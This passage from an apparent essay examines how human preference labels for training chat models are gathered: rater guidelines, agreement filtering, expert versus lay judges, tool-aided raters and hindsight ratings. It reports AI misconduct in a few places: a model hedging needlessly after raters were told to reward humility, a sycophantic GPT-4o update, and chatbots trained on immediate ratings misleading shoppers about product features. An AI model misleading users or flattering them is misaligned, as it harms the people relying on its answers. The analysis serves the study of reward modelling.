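| Checking facts | Search the internet when unsure | Searching allowed, chatbots forbidden |
| A question with a false premise | Prefer the answer that pushes back | Generally prefer the answer that addresses the mistake |
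| Formatting nobody requested | Better formatting wins | Prefer formatting that makes the answer easier to read |
| Answers equal in all else | Prefer the shorter | Either length is an acceptable reason |

Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school. Answer A tells a warm story about a slow starter and assures the user that early failure means little. Answer B says in two sentences that Einstein did not fail and had mastered calculus before he was fifteen. A rater who spent last night comforting a child after a bad exam may much prefer A. Under the 2024 rules she must choose B and mark it "much better", because only B is correct. If she chooses A and gives "more encouraging" as her reason, a reviewer can see where she departed from the rules.

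Suppose a parent asks for a short note telling her son that Einstein failed mathematics too. Answer A writes it. Answer B explains that Einstein didn't fail mathematics and offers a note without him. Nvidia's 2024 guidelines put following instructions before correctness, so A arguably wins, although the rule about false premises favors B. In 2025 Nvidia put instructions and accuracy under one heading and told raters to weigh the overall effect of errors instead of counting them. For example, if the question is who won football's Euro 2024, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right. This change doesn't clearly settle which answer to the parent is better, and two conscientious raters could disagree. Nvidia could settle it by adding the case to its examples.

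Style still affects the labels when raters follow the developer's guidelines. In Nvidia's published example of a slight preference, both answers explain photosynthesis correctly, and the preferred one has better formatting and some extra facts. Bold text and lists also won votes on Chatbot Arena, but nobody there had decided that they should. Nvidia did make that decision, so critics who think formatting counts for too much can challenge the company on it.

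In 2025 raters had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so some of the hardest questions were never rated. The rule would cover the question about ibuprofen and naproxen. It may be sensible for a public dataset, but a developer whose model answers such questions needs another source for its standard.

### What agreement can check

Developers commonly keep raters who agree with each other and with experts, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). Agreement is a reasonable test of whether raters are applying a rule they were given, provided the developer checks it before discarding labels.

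*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels, using a version of the statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Suppose two of five raters think answer A is better or much better, while the other three think the same of B. The method keeps the three labels favouring B, which nearly match, and discards the other two. The kappa of 0.890 in the 2025 dataset was also calculated after this kind of filtering. Only the 0.489 shows how consistently people applied the rules, because the other figures cover only the labels that remained after filtering.

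The filtering may well be worthwhile all the same. Wang and colleagues compare reward models on a test in which the model must tell a great answer from a merely good one. Llama models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data scored no more than 60%, where guessing would score 50%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. This looks like a victory for written guidelines until one notices that the first HelpSteer, with its carefully defined scales, did no better than Anthropic's data. It had one rater per answer, and HelpSteer2 had three to five and removed outliers. The prompts and answers also differed, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. But detailed guidelines clearly weren't enough by themselves. (The test is imperfect too: as Wang and colleagues later pointed out, GPT-4 had decided some of its right answers.)

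Raters can agree on labels that are wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some factors that might matter. They suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, the raters who followed the instructions most faithfully did the most harm. Screening for agreement strengthens this kind of bias, because the developer's instructions gave it to all the raters.

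In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported that its researchers agreed with Scale AI's raters on only 38% of choices in one task and 46% in another, even after giving the raters instructions and about 100 worked comparisons. Picking one of four texts at random would give 25% agreement. The paper warned that approval from the same raters would show only that the model had learned to satisfy them, not that their judgments captured what mattered.

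The reasons raters gave for their preferences in Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset offer another check, though a weaker one than it first appears. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort these reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned agreeing with the user or matching the user's style. The researchers take this as a sign that raters followed the advice to concentrate on substance. They may have, but raters who know the rules also know which reasons are acceptable, and someone won over by a confident tone can sincerely write "more accurate".

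### Vague words and missing knowledge

Written guidelines tend to fall back on the general words they were meant to replace. Overall helpfulness is first on Nvidia's 2025 list, and an answer gets the highest score if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of" the request. OpenAI told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which brings back the personal taste that the guidelines were supposed to exclude.

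Raters can answer specific questions more reliably than broad ones. OpenAI first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use it. It instead asked specific questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or contained violence. These questions can miss answers that are harmful in other ways.

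Raters given the same wording can also differ in how strongly they prefer one answer. In the 2025 data, Scale AI's raters mostly judged one answer clearly better, while raters from Translated, which handled languages other than English, much more often judged the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier.

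Guidelines can't give raters knowledge they lack. A rule to search when unsure doesn't help a rater who is confident but wrong. OpenAI told raters to skip tasks beyond their expertise, but some used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they couldn't read. Nvidia evidently didn't expect guidelines to replace expertise. By 2025 it was recruiting people with relevant degrees to judge science answers and people with software jobs to judge code, though it still gave them guidelines.

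### What revising a guideline takes

A defender of guidelines can accept most of this and reply that a developer can easily change its rules, but not its users' tastes. OpenAI could correct its mistaken instruction about humility by telling raters to penalise hedging when the answer is clear.

Rewording a rule is easy, but someone first has to notice that it is failing, and raters who follow the rule will not report a failure that the rule does not count as one. OpenAI's researchers found InstructGPT's hedging by using the model themselves. Developers can also look for failures in the pairs that raters disagree on, which often show where a rule is ambiguous or missing. A developer that removes these pairs from the reward model's training data, as Nvidia's filter does, can still read them.

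It also has to show that the rule caused the failure. Ouyang and colleagues only suspected that theirs had, and called for more research on how different instructions change a model's behaviour. A direct test would have one group of raters label answers under the old rule and another group label the same answers under the new one, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

Correcting the instructions doesn't change the labels raters have already given. Suppose they judged 20,000 pairs like the pumpkin one in favour of the hedged answer before the correction, and another 5,000 against it afterwards. The hedged answer still has 80% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry formula still puts it about 1.4 points ahead. The developer must relabel or discard the old pairs, which it can do only if it recorded which version of the instructions each label was made under. OpenAI amended its instructions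 repeatedly during the InstructGPT project.

Finally, the developer has to test whether the trained model follows the rule. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update.

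## The case for informed experts

A rater following a guideline to prefer the safer answer still has to know which answer is safer. Suppose a chat model writes two programs that look up a customer by name, and both find the right customer when the rater tries them. One of them pastes whatever a visitor types straight into the database command, so a visitor who types a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete everyone's records. A programmer who works with databases would probably spot this in seconds, but a rater who doesn't program may well choose the unsafe program because it is shorter.

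Law and medicine have plenty of similar cases. An answer with the wrong deadline for filing a claim reads as smoothly as one with the right deadline. Training can reward a difference only if some raters notice it or if it correlates with something they notice, such as a careful tone. The best reason to pay for expert raters is that they are more likely to notice these differences.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters notices the flaw in one of two answers, and these raters always pick the sound one. The others choose by style and pick the sound answer with probability $s$. The sound answer then receives

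$$q + (1-q)\,s$$

of the labels. If the flawed answer is a little more pleasant to read, so that $s$ is 0.4, and 10% of raters notice the flaw, the sound answer gets 46% of the labels and loses, however many labels the developer buys. It wins only if more than one rater in six notices the flaw. If 80% of experts notice it, the sound answer gets 88% of their labels, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts it about 2 points ahead.

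Users themselves may want experts to set the standard. For *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who had asked chat models about their condition. The patients rated the tools about 9 out of 10 for convenience but left the final decision to physicians. One said that if the two disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor." A developer that trains on such patients' clicks would be using a standard the patients rank below their doctors' advice.

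In a study by Chen and colleagues, seven physicians scored answers from four chat models. The answers scored well on general facts and lifestyle but consistently worse on medication, where patients had asked about doses without realising that another illness or drug could change the answer. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished wording that suggests more medical authority than the content has. The patients did not score the same answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the faults they would have missed.

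### Trained and general readers of fiction

A much larger experiment showed the same texts to both groups. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should cover.

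The 28 writers then judged the excerpts, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. Each judge saw a human excerpt beside an AI excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The two groups made 10,920 comparisons, some of which used a second set of AI excerpts from models with extra training.

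For the models that had only the instructions, the odds ratio for choosing the AI text on writing quality was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. A ratio below 1 favours the human text. The figure of 0.13 makes it sound as if trained readers chose the AI text about one time in nine, but this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text with probability $p$, it equals

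$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so 0.13 corresponds to choosing the AI text about 27% of the time, and 1.82 to about 57%.

| Texts and question | Trained readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
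| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the trained readers' labels put the human text about 1 point ahead on quality, while the general readers' labels put the AI text about 0.3 points ahead. Three trained and 19 general readers judged each pair, so counting every label equally would unfairly favor the general readers' view. The AI text would win about 53% of the time, and the result would not show the trained readers' strong preference for the human text.

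The general readers probably did not choose carelessly. They had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had a chat model write their explanations. The readers' low kappa is consistent with tastes that differed widely but leaned slightly towards the AI text overall.

The trained readers were also responding to something measurable in the text. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, identified 97% of the prompted AI excerpts. Trained readers chose excerpts less often the more machine-like Pangram rated them, while general readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among trained readers. Subtler faults in the prose may explain some of the rest, but some trained readers may have guessed that a machine wrote an excerpt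 and marked it down for that. They were also judging the work of people with similar training, which may have favored the human texts.

### The reversal after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues next fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram now detected only 3% of the AI excerpts, and both groups preferred the AI text on quality and style.

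Trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI text but switched sides when fine-tuning improved the AI text, so they evidently had no fixed loyalty to human writers. General readers preferred the AI text in both cases, and the two groups differed only on how much better the fine-tuned text was. It is therefore hard to maintain that experts defend good writing while general readers fall for machine prose. A developer choosing between human writing and fine-tuned AI text could have asked general readers and got the same answer.

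The trained readers still had an advantage that the averages don't show, which is that they agreed with each other more. They chose the fine-tuned text on quality only 58% of the time, but their kappa was 0.67, which means that two of them picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time. They largely agreed on which machine excerpts were better than the human excerpts they were paired with and which were worse. Two general readers agreed about 63% of the time, and their shared preference for the AI text would by itself produce 58% agreement. The trained readers' labels therefore contained far more consistent information for scoring individual texts, which is what a reward model does.

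The fine-tuned models improved through training on the authors' books, not on readers' labels, so the experiment is better evidence for training on expert writing than for training on expert judgments.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe how the reversal affected the experts. The paper uses the same 28 writers, with 131 lay judges, so it does not independently confirm the result. When three experts decided each pair by majority vote, the human text won 82.7% of the time against prompted AI, and the AI text won 62% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers later told writers which of the texts they had preferred were AI-generated, and interviewed 21 of them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to value the process and the writer's intention instead of the finished text, but raters who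 use those criteria are no longer judging the answer itself.

### What each group looks for

Readers' explanations of their choices help to show why they differed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning. Being easy to follow matters a good deal in most of what people ask chat models to write, and someone who wants a summary of her insurance policy is probably better served by the lay judges' priorities.

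Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to infer readers' priorities from their ratings, without asking for reasons. They combined five datasets, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher from the differences in those features. They then sorted the readers into two groups by which features helped the prediction most.

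Most lay readers fell into a group whose judgments depended most on sentence length and complexity, range of vocabulary and readability. Most experts fell into a second group, whose judgments depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the two. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

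But their experts and lay readers read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and favoured the AI text 58% of the time. In two others, critics and professional writers compared AI stories with much stronger competition, the work of the novelist Patricio Pron or stories from *The New Yorker*, and favoured the AI text 13% and 2% of the time, respectively. A feature can also help predict a choice only if it varies among the stories a reader sees, so the two profiles may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that training matters, because both groups judged the same pairs.

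### Physicians, patients and antibiotics

Medicine should offer a clearer test than fiction, because whether a treatment works doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the available comparisons are small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 30 questions that people had posted on AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Five physicians and ten lay raters scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

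| Model | Physicians: accuracy | Physicians: completeness | Lay raters: trustworthiness | Lay raters: ease of understanding | Lay raters: actionability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

Lay trust was, at best, an unreliable guide to medical accuracy. Physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy between the three models, but lay raters trusted them about equally. Within each model's answers, trust was almost unrelated to accuracy for ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.03), weakly related for Claude (0.12), and more strongly related for Gemini (0.47).

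Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless call the two groups "generally aligned", which is partly right. They report little separation between models in the lay ratings, but lay scores for actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take, differed by 0.7 points and ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did. Lay raters apparently noticed some of what made the better answers better. The two groups also scored different qualities, which is a more serious problem. Nobody asked the lay raters which answers were accurate, so the study can't show that they would have been wrong. With 15 raters and 30 questions, it gives only a rough idea of how far trust diverges from accuracy.

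In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) tested whether people accept accurate medical advice. They approached 200 adults on one large campus in Bangalore and showed the first 100 of them pairs of nearly identical chats about a common cold, a small child's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, one chatbot recommended the treatment in medical guidelines and the other recommended one that is common locally but contrary to the guidelines, such as antibiotics for the cold.

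The chatbot that did not follow the guidelines was preferred by 54% of participants, which is not significantly different from an even split. Among those with no more than a school education, 72% preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Many saw advice to rest as a failure to act. "Action is better than doing nothing," one said, and another asked why anyone would take time off work to be told to go home without a tablet. Only two people mentioned that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. Some also called the prescribing chatbot smarter or more empathetic, although the two chatbots differed little except in the treatment they recommended.

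Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the same prescribing chatbot beside one that gave the accurate advice with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85% preferred the accurate advice. Because the prescribing chatbot gave no explanation, participants may have preferred the other chatbot's advice because it was correct or because it came with a reason. The result therefore can't show that a sentence of information in the answer is enough for lay raters to judge well. A model trained on such choices might learn to give equally persuasive reasons for bad advice. The participants were also a convenience sample from a single campus, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere in India, let alone in other countries.

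### The price of an expert's label

Experts cost more than general readers, and there are fewer of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, and paid general readers about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes six minutes, which is a guess, a general reader's comparison costs about $1.50, so the same budget buys about five times as many.

Extra labels can make up for inconsistency. If single raters agree with a kappa of $\kappa$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of roughly

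$$\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

Based on the figures for prompted text, it takes about eight general readers to judge quality as consistently as one trained reader. The eight would cost $12 and the trained reader $7.50, so the trained reader is the better buy on consistency alone. In the medical comparison, the average of ten lay raters was about as reliable as the average of five physicians, with ICCs of 0.50 and 0.49. One physician was worth about two lay raters by this measure, but a physician's time usually costs far more than twice as much as a student's.

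These calculations compare only how consistently each group applies its own standard. If fewer than one in six lay raters notice the unsafe database command in the earlier example, their labels will favour the wrong program, however little each label costs.

The usual way to limit cost is to reserve experts for questions that need them, as Nvidia did for science and code. Sorting questions by subject is fairly easy, but matching each one with the right specialist is harder. The physicians who judged the AskDocs answers included people working in radiology and anaesthetics, who may have had no special knowledge of many of the complaints. Experts can also put some of their knowledge into a rubric. Chen and colleagues' physicians helped define scales for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical guidance. Lay raters could probably apply the clarity scale, but they would still need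 medical knowledge to score safety.

A qualification doesn't guarantee that someone will apply the right standard. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of Indian doctors said they had prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. If a developer recruited these doctors as raters, their ratings might reflect the same local custom. It seems plausible that doctors often prescribe to satisfy the patient, and would answer differently if asked only whether the treatment works. If so, the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of rater. Even well-informed specialists may disagree, as psychiatrists have when judging chat models' answers.

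### Experts and the people who read the answers

Experts can also be poor judges of what other people understand, since they may not notice that a sentence is difficult. In the AskDocs comparison, ChatGPT ranked first with physicians for accuracy and last with lay raters for ease of understanding. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay raters to follow (correlation −0.37). Afolabi and colleagues computed 45 such correlations and found eight that were significant, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

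Dividing the work would help, with experts judging whether an answer is right and its intended readers judging whether it is clear. This fits Coyne's proposal to collect separate labels for separate questions. The explanation in the Indian study suggests that a developer can sometimes satisfy both groups by keeping the experts' advice and presenting it differently.

It isn't obvious that the lay readers of fiction made a mistake. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers broadly representative of people who buy books. If graduates of writing programmes find a passage clichéd and these readers enjoy it, the graduates can explain their objection, but they can't point to a fact that these readers got wrong. In Coyne's terms, a physician's label on antibiotics is evidence about a fact, while a trained reader's label on a short story is closer to evidence about one community's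 taste. A developer needs a further reason to train everyone's chat model on that taste.

One possible reason is that readers may like a cliché in a single comparison but tire of it when they use the same model every day and keep seeing it. Trained readers have already read enough to be tired of it, so their judgment may predict what regular users will come to think. The experiments did not test this because they recorded only what readers preferred at one sitting.

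### Whether expert labels make better reward models

It is fairly well established that experts judge fiction differently from lay people, and plausible, on much thinner evidence, that they judge medicine differently too. This doesn't show that a reward model trained on expert labels is better than one trained on lay labels at the same cost. Neither Chakrabarty and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues trained a reward model on either group's labels. Marco and colleagues came closest, with classifiers that predicted individual readers' preferences, but they used the classifiers to describe the readers, not to train a language model. Nvidia's datasets don't settle the question because the company changed its raters, rules and prompts at the same time.

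The experts' advantage may not always carry over to the trained reward model. With $10,000, a developer could buy about 1,300 labels from trained readers at $7.50 each, or about 6,700 from general readers at $1.50. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 labels to do much better than chance, more than the expert budget would buy, although a developer who starts from a better model may need fewer. A small expert dataset also covers fewer kinds of question, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

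The reward model must also be able to detect what the experts detected. If it can't distinguish a dangerous drug combination from a harmless one, it will learn to reward other features that the experts' chosen answers share, such as warnings and technical vocabulary. The trained chat model might then sound more like a physician without giving safer advice. Lay users would probably trust it more, which would make the problem hard to notice.

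To test this directly, researchers could give two teams the same budget and the same pool of questions. One team would buy expert labels and the other lay labels, and each would use its labels to train a reward model and then a chat model. Neither group of raters should grade the final answers, since each would probably favour the model trained on labels like its own. In programming, the researchers could attack the code and count how often it fails. In medicine, they could use questions on drug interactions with well-documented answers. Fiction has no comparable check, so a test there could show which readers each model pleases, but the developer would still have to choose between the models.

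## The case for judgments made with time, tools or hindsight

Suppose the woman with the bad back chooses the confident answer about ibuprofen and naproxen, then reads the leaflet in the naproxen box, which warns against combining them. She would now choose the other answer. She changed her mind because she learned something, not because someone overruled her with a company policy or a physician's opinion. A developer that wants to serve her has little reason to train on her first choice.

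The best argument for collecting labels late is that users still make the decision but know more when they make it. Users have a good claim to decide what suits them, but that claim is weaker when they lack a fact that would change their decision. A developer can wait until users have checked the facts, thought the matter over or seen how the advice turned out. Experts benefit too, since a radiologist who looks up a drug interaction may judge it better than a specialist who relies on memory.

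A first reaction is enough for some questions, such as which of two birthday greetings is better. For the rest, the developer has to decide what kind of help to pay for. More time helps a rater notice what is already in an answer, but she can't use it to confirm that a court case the answer cites exists, which she might be able to do with a search engine. To learn what someone did after reading the answer, she needs hindsight.

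### What search and AI tools added

Nvidia told its raters to search when unsure, but its datasets can't show what difference this made. Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, tested this more directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks, most of which test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. They then had raters judge more pairs of answers under three conditions and measured how much the resulting data improved the model.

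In the first condition, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also had a language model's notes on the pair. The notes classified the task, described how objective and how controversial the choice was, listed what a user would want from a good answer, and gave guidance for judging that pair. In the third, raters also had a detailed protocol, search engines and AI assistants, some specialising in mathematics or code. They had to search when a task involved checking facts, and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. They could not leave the decision entirely to the AI.

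| What raters had | Reward model score | Gain over the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation and answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Conversation, answers and notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| All of these, plus the protocol, search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same raters worked under all three conditions. Liu and colleagues gave them a separate subset of pairs for each condition, because they might have remembered pairs they had already judged. The subsets had similar mixes of task, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, the researchers also trained a reward model on each subset, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

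The choice of subset alone could make a difference of 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided raters is smaller than that, and the further 0.7 from the notes is barely larger. The last step added 2.1 points, which the choice of subset is much less likely to explain. The exact size of the gain is less certain, since a separate comparison in the same paper found that human checking added 2.3 points over the starting model, not 3.2.

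The studies of expert and lay readers compared different people and trained no reward model on their labels. This experiment kept the same people and changed their working conditions, and the resulting reward model was better. But raters in the third condition, who had search and AI tools, presumably also took longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came mostly from the search results, the AI's opinion, the protocol or the extra time. A condition with search but no AI would have helped a good deal in separating these effects.

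Another doubt is that raters who consult an AI assistant could do better partly by adopting preferences that AI models share. This could happen on one of the benchmarks, where GPT-4 rated the answers and people then verified the data. It is mostly not a concern for the benchmarks whose answers a program can check, but the reported average combines both kinds.

### Ratings given after the outcome

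A user who believes a chatbot's claim about a television has no reason to check it, and finds out whether it was true only when the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the user's rating at that point, or at least after a simulation of it.

Their argument is that a user who rates advice on the spot is partly rating her own forecast of how things will go, and the advice has just shaped that forecast. Let $z$ be her state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well she fares if the world is $s$ and she acts on $z$. An immediate rating and a rating with hindsight then reflect, respectively,

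$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot|z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

where $b$ is what she now believes about the world and $P$ comes from a simulator that has not read the conversation. The chatbot can raise either quantity by leading her to a better decision. It can also raise the first by telling her that the television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The second doesn't change when she merely believes something false, and it falls if she buys the wrong television as a result.

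Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop, where a customer needs a product with a certain feature and sees three options, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It chose a product after consulting each of two chatbots, then said which chatbot had served it better. It gave this verdict either straight after deciding or after learning whether what it had bought met its requirement. The researchers used 10,000 verdicts of each kind to train smaller chat models.

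The researchers scored the benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,200 when a $900 product would have been suitable gets 0.75. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate verdicts, simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight verdicts, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18.

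The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people in the United States. Each participant received a product requirement, consulted one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained on hindsight verdicts |
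| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked customers to rate the chat when it ended would have seen no real difference between these chatbots. The A/B tests of the GPT-4o update may have failed for a similar reason, although nobody has shown that flattery affects users through their forecasts.

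The drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had just read that their purchase lacked the one feature they needed, and they were spending imaginary money to meet somebody else's requirement. The figures for actual benefit are better evidence because they don't depend on how participants felt.

No human rater supplied the training verdicts. To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, though, a simulated customer that matched the majority just three times in four would still get all ten right about one time in 18. So the experiment supports training on simulated hindsight for this kind of purchase, but it didn't test how well a reward model would learn from real people who had lived with the results.

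### When a simulated outcome can be trusted

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulator's errors. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with the small model they were training, which predicted outcomes less accurately. The average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

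But a chatbot can learn to give bad advice without misleading anybody if the simulator's predictions are wrong. If the simulator wrongly predicts that antibiotics shorten a cold, the simulated patient who took them will report a quick recovery, and training will favour recommending them. More simulations don't help, because every label has the same error. The shop avoided this problem because the simulator only had to report whether a product had a feature, which was listed in a table.

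Even an accurate simulator can mislead a rater who sees only one outcome. Suppose wrong advice about painkillers seriously harms one in 200 people who follow it (an invented figure). The rater will see no harm 199 times out of 200, and may then prefer that advice if it was clear and reassuring. Hindsight based on one real outcome has the same problem. For rare and serious harms, raters probably need to see how likely the harm is instead of one person's outcome.

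The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see $N$ steps into the future, the measured difference in value between two chatbots lies within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and $r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ is the range of possible rewards at a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the total at stake is 10. The possible error is about 0.05 after 50 steps but 3.1 after ten, so a short preview guarantees little about advice whose costs come late. The researchers themselves think that complex situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt to the case.

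Finally, a customer judging in hindsight can't object to a mistake she never discovers. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight tells her that only the $950 one does. She buys it and has no complaint because the racks adjust, although she has paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", in which the customer learns about every option. A simulator can provide that information for a shop with three products, but nobody can provide it for a user who asks whether to leave her job.

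### Whether a more elaborate question helps

Extra time helps raters only if they spend it on the right things, and a rubric can direct their attention. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with simple choices between two answers. The study recruited 51 practising lawyers and used 30 tasks typical of large American firms, such as analysing a court order or redrafting an indemnification clause.

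Such tasks have no answer key, so the researchers created the differences in quality themselves. They instructed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance, and generated 50 versions at each level for every task. For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level. Lawyers scored the three versions against a rubric written by legal experts on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others, but no lawyer used both methods on the same task.

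When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric scores had only 0.15. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

Single judgments separated the levels much less clearly. Lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 67% of comparisons, and rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time, counting ties as half. On average, lawyers made 17 comparisons between any two levels on a task. If each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling produces an equally clean ranking when the lawyers share a bias, as they may have here.

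The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a program that always chose the longer answer would have easily beaten the lawyers. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers return to pairs they had already judged. They kept the excellent answer but replaced the weaker one, which had been too short, with a version that was too long by about the same amount. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the replacement had about 2,000. Across 300 such comparisons, the excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

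To estimate how much length had contributed, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ that of everything else, in percentage points, then

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage went with their length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the remaining share that runs from 6% to 57%. As with the votes on Chatbot Arena, not all of the effect of length is necessarily bias.

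In half of the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by roughly 600 words or more, but someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through only about 460 in 1.9 minutes. Lawyers had often read part of the material already, because each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, but many must still have skimmed. Yang and colleagues also suggest that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer.

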